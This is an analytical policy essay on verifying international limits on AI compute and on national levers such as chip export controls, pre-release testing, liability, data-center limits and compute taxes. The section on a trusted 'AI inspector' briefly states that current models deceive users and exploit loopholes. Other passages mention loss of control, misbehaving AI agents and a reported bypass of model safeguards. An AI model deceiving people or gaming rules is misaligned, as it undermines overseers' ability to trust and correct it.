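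## Whether limits on AI development can be verified

A country in a trust dilemma will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. Governments that distrust each other usually get that confidence through verification, which means checking that the other side keeps its commitments. With AI, they would have to check that declared data centers are used only as their owners say, and that nobody has undeclared ones.

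In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three depend on technology: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

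Verification methods that depend on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. In August 2026, IFP counted barely 50 people worldwide working on these problems, and it called that count optimistic.

### How many chips a violation takes

Most proposals limit compute because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for estimating how much a customer has used:

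compute = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips

A chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it reaches 40 percent of that in practice (its utilization), it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A thousand such chips would reach the draft treaty's ceiling for new models, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about five years. Scher and colleagues allow two years for a cluster of that size, which would require the chips to run about 2.5 times as fast. That is possible with less precise arithmetic and higher utilization.

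Better algorithms shorten both times. The table shows how long it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today if the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

| Years of progress | Compute needed | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 7 months |
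| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1 day | 2 months |

The estimate dates from 2024, before AI did much of the coding at frontier developers, so progress may now be faster. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, then after one year of progress 16 chips would take six months, and after two years they would take 18 days.

A cheat could also finish sooner by waiting for training methods to improve. If their efficiency triples each year, the owner of 16 chips would do best to wait about 18 months and then train for just under a year, which takes two and a half years in total instead of the five needed when starting immediately. A ban on large training runs that still allowed research would therefore become less effective over time, even if nobody acquired another chip.

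A higher ceiling on training compute is easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest ceiling in three days but need nearly eight years to reach the highest. If training became three times more efficient each year, however, then after two years the same site would need less than eleven months to match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. The highest ceiling also permits far more capable models from the start.

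### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks in their production, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today and think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Tracking would still fail if chips disappeared on the way or a government kept inspectors out of a factory, and smaller violations would require fewer missing chips.

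Tracking new chips doesn't locate existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its public catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the total. They think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100-class chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes, or 10²⁷ in 29 days. That is an upper limit on the computing somebody could hide, and the missing chips probably have many owners.

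Satellites can find data centers without the host country's cooperation, but only large ones. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, an automated classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

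Electricity records have similar limits as a way to find secret data centers. A 10-megawatt data center uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some chemical plants. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret project could block. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all.

These methods work best when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their estimate for satellites relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site of 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's ceiling in a month, and neither satellites nor electricity records would reliably find it. Investigators would depend mainly on informants, intercepted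 communications and sales records.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

From the outside, a data center training a forbidden model can look like one answering customers' questions, so the simplest way to check is to send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as "currently deployable", but they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. If inspectors came every 90 days, a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish three forbidden runs between visits.

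Inspectors can be most certain about chips that are switched off. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Checking a working data center is much harder. Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing framework with four levels. The highest combines surprise visits, tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, and they say it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

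Chips could also log their own activity. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that protects data during processing, and stronger versions could keep a secure record of which programs a chip runs. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually be the verification method with the smallest margin of error. But the chips' owner can open them and tamper with them, and a buyer in one country has to trust that a designer in another hasn't left a hidden way in. Older chips might also need to be replaced.

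Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. During a large training run, the chips constantly exchange results, and a tap on the cables can record this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture the traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the design is only schematic so far. Existing data centers could add some kinds of tap without replacing their chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips. Researchers don't yet know how to prove from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

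Power use can also indicate what chips are doing, because training and answering questions draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that readings of the current supplied to Nvidia chips can reveal training hidden within a declared service. However, the method compares new readings with a baseline recording, so it can fail without warning if the baseline is corrupted.

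By late 2026, some of this technology was being tested in small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own test of network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These experiments are useful, but a rack is thousands of times smaller than a frontier data center, and a national intelligence service could put far more effort into cheating.

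### Confirming a claim without revealing the model

An inspector who can read everything in a data center can also steal the models stored there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Full access would also expose a company's research methods and customers' data, and a government's military plans. Whoever demanded it from a rival would have to offer the same in return.

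Researchers want to verify narrow claims while keeping everything else secret. Amodo gives three examples: that a group of chips is running models, not training them, that a particular model has passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses the agreed code and data.

One way to check such a claim is to repeat a small part of the work. The operator keeps records of the code, data and successive versions of the model, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the operator later changed the record. The inspectors pick parts of the work at random, and a sealed computer that both sides trust reruns them and compares the results with the records. The inspectors learn only whether the results match, and the computer then erases its memory.

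Inspectors can catch large-scale cheating by repeating a small share of the recorded computing work. If they check a random 1 percent of the pieces and the operator has falsified 300, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. These checks cover only recorded work, so inspectors would also need power meters or similar sensors to confirm that the chips did nothing else.

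Other problems remain unsolved. The same program can give slightly different results on two runs, so the comparison must allow small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within them. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could design code or data to fool a partial rerun. American and Chinese experts would also each have to be sure that the other side hadn't tampered with the sealed computer.

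IFP also describes an AI inspector, a trusted AI system that would examine a company's secrets, answer one question, such as whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory of the secrets erased. This could work for questions that are hard to reduce to a calculation. But both governments would have to trust the system's training, and many people support limits because current models deceive their users and exploit loopholes.

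### People inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can learn things a power meter can't measure, such as why a team is running an experiment. Amodei calls evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of a commitment to slow down. Leicht and Singer expect evaluators to see internal models, logs, working practices and communications.

In September 2026, American AI companies agreed with Trump on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors hired under a voluntary agreement won't necessarily have as much access as employees, and they may worry that an unwelcome finding will lose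 them the contract.

Evaluators could check a limit on the pace of AI development by examining how a company divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its user, chips, running time and, where relevant, its model and data. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and research that improves capabilities. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of the compute without pacing and 20 percent with it.

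Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method wouldn't be reliable during a slowdown, when companies would be under pressure to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent, but nobody has tested that figure against a company determined to cheat. If the figure means 6 percent of all a company's compute, a company capped at 20 percent might really be using 26 percent. Because a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, those companies would also have to share information about their customers.

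The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid the hardest part of distinguishing safety research from work that improves models. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the results and code. If a company used this share to improve its models instead, its competitors could copy the research. But too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their most valuable methods.

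Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say the programs' success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the violation, at least one person in a group of 500 almost certainly would. In a group of 20, the chance is only 18 percent, and a government could pick those 20 for their loyalty or threaten their families. Interviews have the same weakness if participants can lie convincingly.

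### What counting chips misses

A developer can save compute through distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. An inspector counting chips would see only a modest training run, and the questions can resemble ordinary customer traffic. Companies can look for suspicious accounts, but a rival could spread its questions across many accounts. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It puts China four to eight months behind the United States but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

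A developer that further trains an existing model, such as an open-weight one, needs even less compute. The draft treaty limits such training to 10²³ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in three days, and 16 chips in six months. Someone who steals a finished model can use it without training anything. Security rules and inspections can make theft less likely, but a register of chips won't show who has a stolen copy.

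A limit on training compute would not cover improvements made while models are running. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved results by letting models use more compute on each answer, and a company can have many copies work on the same problem. Much of modern training also looks like ordinary use, because a model makes thousands of attempts at a task and the developer later trains it on the successful ones. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could stockpile these attempts during a pause on training and use them later. Inspectors would therefore have to check what happens to a model's answers as well as whether chips are being used for training.

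Some research needs hardly any compute, so neither satellites nor power meters would reveal it. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a large research program, but no known method can show that a small one doesn't exist.

### Which commitments can be checked

How well a commitment can be checked depends on what it limits and who might cheat. US prosecutors can charge a company that lies to an auditor, but a government that lies to another government controls its own courts and can use its intelligence services to help hide the violation.

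| Commitment | Among American companies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| No very large training runs | Checkable now with audits and legal penalties | Checkable now at known sites if the chips are switched off; otherwise needs further development |
| A pace limit | A waiting period is mostly checkable now; compute shares need trials | Needs further development |
| A limit on automated research | Partly checkable now by evaluators | Needs further development |
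| No small hidden training runs or research that uses little compute | No known reliable method | No known reliable method |

A waiting period is the easiest pace limit to check inside a company, because an evaluator can compare the date a model finished training with the date it was first used in research. One option from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Evaluators would need more judgment to decide which tasks count as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do with practice. To verify a limit between countries, inspectors would also have to prove which model each group of chips was running and for what purpose.

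IFP thinks the United States may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action. But if the United States and China agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that the centers stayed closed, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better verification tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work. IFP warns that without them, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

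## Whether national measures can add up to a slowdown

A treaty between rivals depends on verification tools that engineers are still developing, but national laws can start without them because a government can inspect, sue and tax companies on its own territory. If many separate decisions drive the race, governments might slow it by changing many of them, with measures that affect chip sales, model releases, liability for harm, data center locations, the price of compute and public funding.

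Any such measure has to work against very fast growth. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose a measure keeps developers' compute a fraction *f* below what it would have been. At that growth rate, they reach any given level later by

delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln 3.3

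Losing a tenth of available compute causes a delay of about a month, and losing half causes a delay of seven months. Growth in compute may be slowing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate losing half would cause a delay of nine months. Because compute is only one source of progress, this calculation gives a rough idea of the size of a measure's effect and can't be used to predict when superintelligence would arrive.

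### Four years of chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department, and the rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A year later, officials changed the performance thresholds and extended the controls on machines to 21 other countries that were under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From November 2023, exporters also needed a license to supply a Chinese company's overseas branches.

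In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It had just stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the earlier limits. In January 2026 it loosened the controls and began reviewing exports of chips such as Nvidia's more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify, among other things, that there was enough supply for American customers.

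These reversals caused confusion about which rules still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a license. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department told exporters that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

Chinese companies could still use chips they weren't allowed to buy by renting them remotely from data centers in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Data centers already serving such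 customers have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too.

The rule's threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centers. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. By the arithmetic used earlier for verification, 760 chips would reach the draft treaty's ceiling for new models in about 38 days. A Chinese developer might also rent that many at each of several unlinked sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could use the chips to answer customers' questions or generate data for later training.

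### What the controls have cost China

According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It will make about a quarter as many chips, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Export controls are a large part of the reason, because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines needed to make the densest chips. China probably won't have its own before 2030.

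The shortage shows in China's data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably holds. By their estimate, the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90 percent confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. This comparison covers only two sites, but of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

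For the two countries as a whole, the gap is smaller. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States will have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. If the US government stopped smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdrew permission to sell the H200, the ratio would rise to twelve. These three channels would therefore supply about half of Chinese companies' compute, and losing them would set those companies back by about seven months of growth at the world rate.

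The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026). This is the most direct evidence that the new rule could slow a frontier developer, but it is a forecast, and a model released after a year may improve more than one released after six months.

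A lag in compute also doesn't produce an equal lag in models. At the world growth rate, having a sixth of the compute is equivalent to being 18 months behind, yet the best Chinese models were only some months behind the American ones in late 2026. Published methods and distillation probably explain much of why the models were closer than the compute, and chip controls don't directly affect either.

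### Smuggling, renting and self-reliance

The best-known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US officials were investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. On November 23, 2026, after leaks had made the case a scandal, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he hadn't known of any diversion through Megaspeed. Whatever the investigations find, the controls depend on enforcement by an agency that is open to lobbying.

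American chips and cloud services also help Chinese AI models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. The November rule covers computing for Chinese companies, so it probably doesn't stop an American cloud company from running a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers.

Critics, including Huang, argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, but the controls have given that industry customers with few alternatives. Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). To make up for weaker chips, Huawei is building larger ones and plans systems that link 8,192 of them. Somala and Bye still expect it to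 remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

Whether this pressure defeats the purpose of the controls depends on how well Chinese chipmaking does. The table gives Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times more compute the United States would have than China in 2030. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies.

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
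|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave China further behind in either column. But if the controls themselves cause Chinese chipmaking to grow quickly, we should compare strict controls and fast growth with looser controls and slow growth. The ratio is five in both cases, so the controls would give the United States no larger lead in 2030. They would still have widened the gap in the years before, which could matter a great deal if superintelligence is close.

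China has begun to build similar controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft would barely slow American developers, since they don't depend on Chinese models for their research. It may matter mainly because it requires officials to track who develops and exports the most capable systems, and any future limit would need such records.

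### How slowing a rival can speed up the race

Export controls change who gets the chips more than how many exist. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip it can't ship to China goes to another buyer, often an American company closer to the frontier. The controls could then bring superintelligence slightly sooner, even while delaying China's development of it.

Export controls can also weaken the trust on which mutual restraint depends. China's leaders might take tighter controls as evidence that the United States intends to win, and conclude that they must build their own chips and press on. The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls have blocked international work on AI safety, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. American leaders also have a reason to hurry if they think China will eventually make enough chips of its own, because they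 would want to use their advantage before it disappears.

Supporters of export controls reply that the United States can't risk slowing down unless something slows China. Rhodium Group attributes this reasoning to Anthropic and to many officials and analysts who favor a hard line on China. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a lead produces a slowdown only if American developers use it to slow down, and no US law requires them to. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, so the time to use the lead is also limited.

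A government that wanted controls to slow the whole race would have to pair them with limits at home and offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint it could verify. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands makes the related argument that if the United States considers pacing its own development, it must get serious about ensuring that China holds back too.

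### Testing and the power to block a model

Testing a model before release slows its developer because the test takes time and a model that fails can't go on sale. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The accusation is plausible because a rich company can afford testing more easily than a new one.

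The US government showed the same month that it could already stop a leading model within a day. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the company concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but the department's letter gave no details. Lawyers dispute whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

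The episode is poor evidence that blocking models slows the race. The order covered two models from one company, Anthropic, so its competitors could keep selling theirs, and it did not require Anthropic to stop developing its next model. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with a standard process that would apply to every developer.

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would do roughly that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release, which would close the largest gap in ordinary product testing. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or how much goes into developing them. These powers could support the speed limits on automated research that Amodei favors. The commerce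 secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. At Epoch's growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about sixfold in that time.

A national test covers everyone who wants to sell in the country, including foreign companies. The American market is large enough that many would comply. But a Chinese laboratory can publish an open-weight model without selling anything in the United States, and a developer that uses its best model only for research in another country never has to submit it for testing.

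### Liability

Developers who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to take more care, and sometimes to wait. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that combined a duty of care with the power to block models, but would also have overridden state AI laws.

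Unlike a fixed waiting period, liability puts most of its pressure on the riskiest work, and officials don't have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Amodei fears that a group of misbehaving AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash and credit. The risk of damage beyond that amount wouldn't deter the company any further, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Compulsory insurance could help with disasters that are too large for a company to pay for but fall short of extinction, if insurers could price them. American courts would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

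### Voters against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favor of data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centers outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

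*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes these votes mainly to anger over utility costs and pollution. The votes and the limits reflect those concerns, not concern about superintelligence. A 25-megawatt center can hold about 25,000 H100-class chips, enough to exceed the draft treaty's training ceiling in a little over a day.

Local refusals have so far had little effect on total data center construction. Towns and counties adopted 173 moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 a year earlier, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Yet Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, which is 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts companies expect to bring online in 2027. If nobody built the delayed capacity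 elsewhere, growth at Epoch's rate would make up the loss in less than three weeks.

There is some evidence on the other side. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that developers facing local opposition canceled at least $260 billion of American projects in 2026. Opposition may not have caused every cancellation, and some of the money probably went to other sites.

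The effect could be larger from 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts of datacenter capacity that year, and builders haven't started on most of it. It calls a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A statewide freeze would delay developers longer than a single town's refusal, because they couldn't just try the next county. They would have to find power and land for several gigawatts outside Texas, which could take a year or more.

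Whether refusing data centers reduces total capacity or only moves it depends on which input is scarce. If chips are the bottleneck, every chip will still be used, perhaps in another state or abroad. If power and permits are the bottleneck, chips sit in warehouses and total capacity falls. China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports that its power boom could help it narrow the gap. A national limit on American data centers would therefore slow only the United States, unless chip controls remained tight enough to keep the unused chips from going to China.

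### Taxes and public money

A tax on compute would make every training run more expensive. If developers' budgets stayed the same, a 20 percent tax would cut the compute they could buy by a sixth and delay them by about eight weeks. A tax that doubled the price would delay them by seven months. Either delay would happen only once, because growth would then continue from the lower level. To keep slowing growth, the tax would have to rise every year, and investors who expect enormous profits might pay it. Companies could also train their models in countries without the tax.

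Ending existing subsidies would be an easier first step. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas in November, wants the state to end its sales-tax exemption for data centers, which Ruddock says may cost the state about $3.3 billion. The revenue might be useful, but the state sales tax is 6.25 percent, and even if every developer in the world paid that on all their compute, the delay would be less than three weeks.

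Governments could also attach conditions to the money they spend. The Pentagon could buy AI only from developers that accept embedded evaluators, and states could require the same in return for tax breaks. So far, the clearest use of this spending power has been against a company that wanted limits. When Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using its models could no longer do business with the Pentagon, according to Rasser. Because the threat extended to Anthropic's customers, it was much stronger than the loss of one contract. But such conditions mostly change which developer leads, because one developer can refuse them and a rival can take the work, as OpenAI did.

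### Which levers slow whom

Several of these measures slow only the country that uses them if it acts alone, but would slow everyone if the United States and China both used them.

| Lever | United States alone | United States and China together |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow China | Slow both only if China's own controls cut off something American chipmakers need |
| Testing with power to block | Slows American developers and foreign ones that need the American market | Slows nearly everyone, most if it covers internal use |
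| Liability | Slows the riskiest American work somewhat | Slows everyone somewhat, if courts enforce it |
| National limits on data centers | Slow American developers | Slow everyone |
| Local refusals | Mostly move construction | Mostly move construction |
| Compute tax | Delays American developers once | Delays everyone once |
| Conditions on public money | Mostly change who leads | Slow everyone only if no major developer can do without the money |

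The delays partly overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their sum. A company whose new model is waiting 60 days for a test can spend those days training the next one, and a chip tax doesn't further slow a company if it only stops it from buying chips it has no power to run. Most of the measures also cause a one-time delay of weeks or months. For a lasting slowdown, governments would have to reduce the rate of growth. If computing capacity grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, developers would need about two years to gain what they now gain in one. Of the measures in the table, only national limits on data centers and sustained limits on chips could plausibly do this, and improvements in training methods would offset part of the effect.

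### Acting together without a treaty

Two governments can restrain their own companies at the same time without signing an agreement. Each might do so to protect its power grid, its banks or its control over its AI companies, and those reasons would keep some measures in place even if the other country cheated. A government that requires tests because it fears a cyberattack from a runaway model still needs them after its rival drops its own.

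Countries need some further reason to keep measures that go beyond their own needs. Congress could, for example, cap new data-center capacity for a year at a time and renew the cap only if China's construction stayed below a stated level. China could do the same. Each could watch the other's largest sites by satellite, and a government that exceeded the limit would gain at most a year's head start in building. Shared suppliers could also help by limiting sales, since both countries depend on a few companies for advanced chips and the machines that make them. But those suppliers are mostly in countries allied with the United States, so China would see this as American control unless the same limits applied to American buyers.

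Separate national limits could work for data centers, because they are large, slow to build and hard to hide. They would work much less well for tests and for limits on internal research, where neither government could see whether the other was enforcing its own law. Without a common text, the two countries might also define the limits differently, and each could honestly believe that the other was cheating. National measures might delay superintelligence by some months, perhaps by a year or more if both countries limited construction. They would be least reliable when AI was close to automating its own research, because a government could then expect to gain the most by quietly relaxing its rules.

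## What earlier agreements on dangerous technologies achieved

Governments have had strong reasons to cheat on agreements before, and some of those agreements worked anyway. Both sides of the superintelligence debate cite this record. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing the spread of nuclear weapons, and cite weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI differs so much from nuclear technology that the comparison raises false hopes.

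Most scholars who look for precedents start with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. But governments have also limited biological weapons and ozone-depleting gases, and scientists have sometimes restrained their own work without a treaty.

### Three attempts to control nuclear weapons

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, an American committee proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's raw material for bombs and run every dangerous nuclear facility. It thought inspections alone wouldn't be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, made it harsher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that his version would have abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters and begun with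 a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until later stages. The Soviet Union wanted all atomic bombs destroyed first, within three months, and each country to punish its own violators. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Both countries had kept working on bombs during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and the two countries' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because mistrust, conflicting interests and propaganda all worked against agreement. Each side also wanted the other to expose or disarm itself first. Hatz cites another study's lesson that a rival won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Amodei's promise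 that the United States won't lose its lead by pacing could make rivals suspicious for the same reason.

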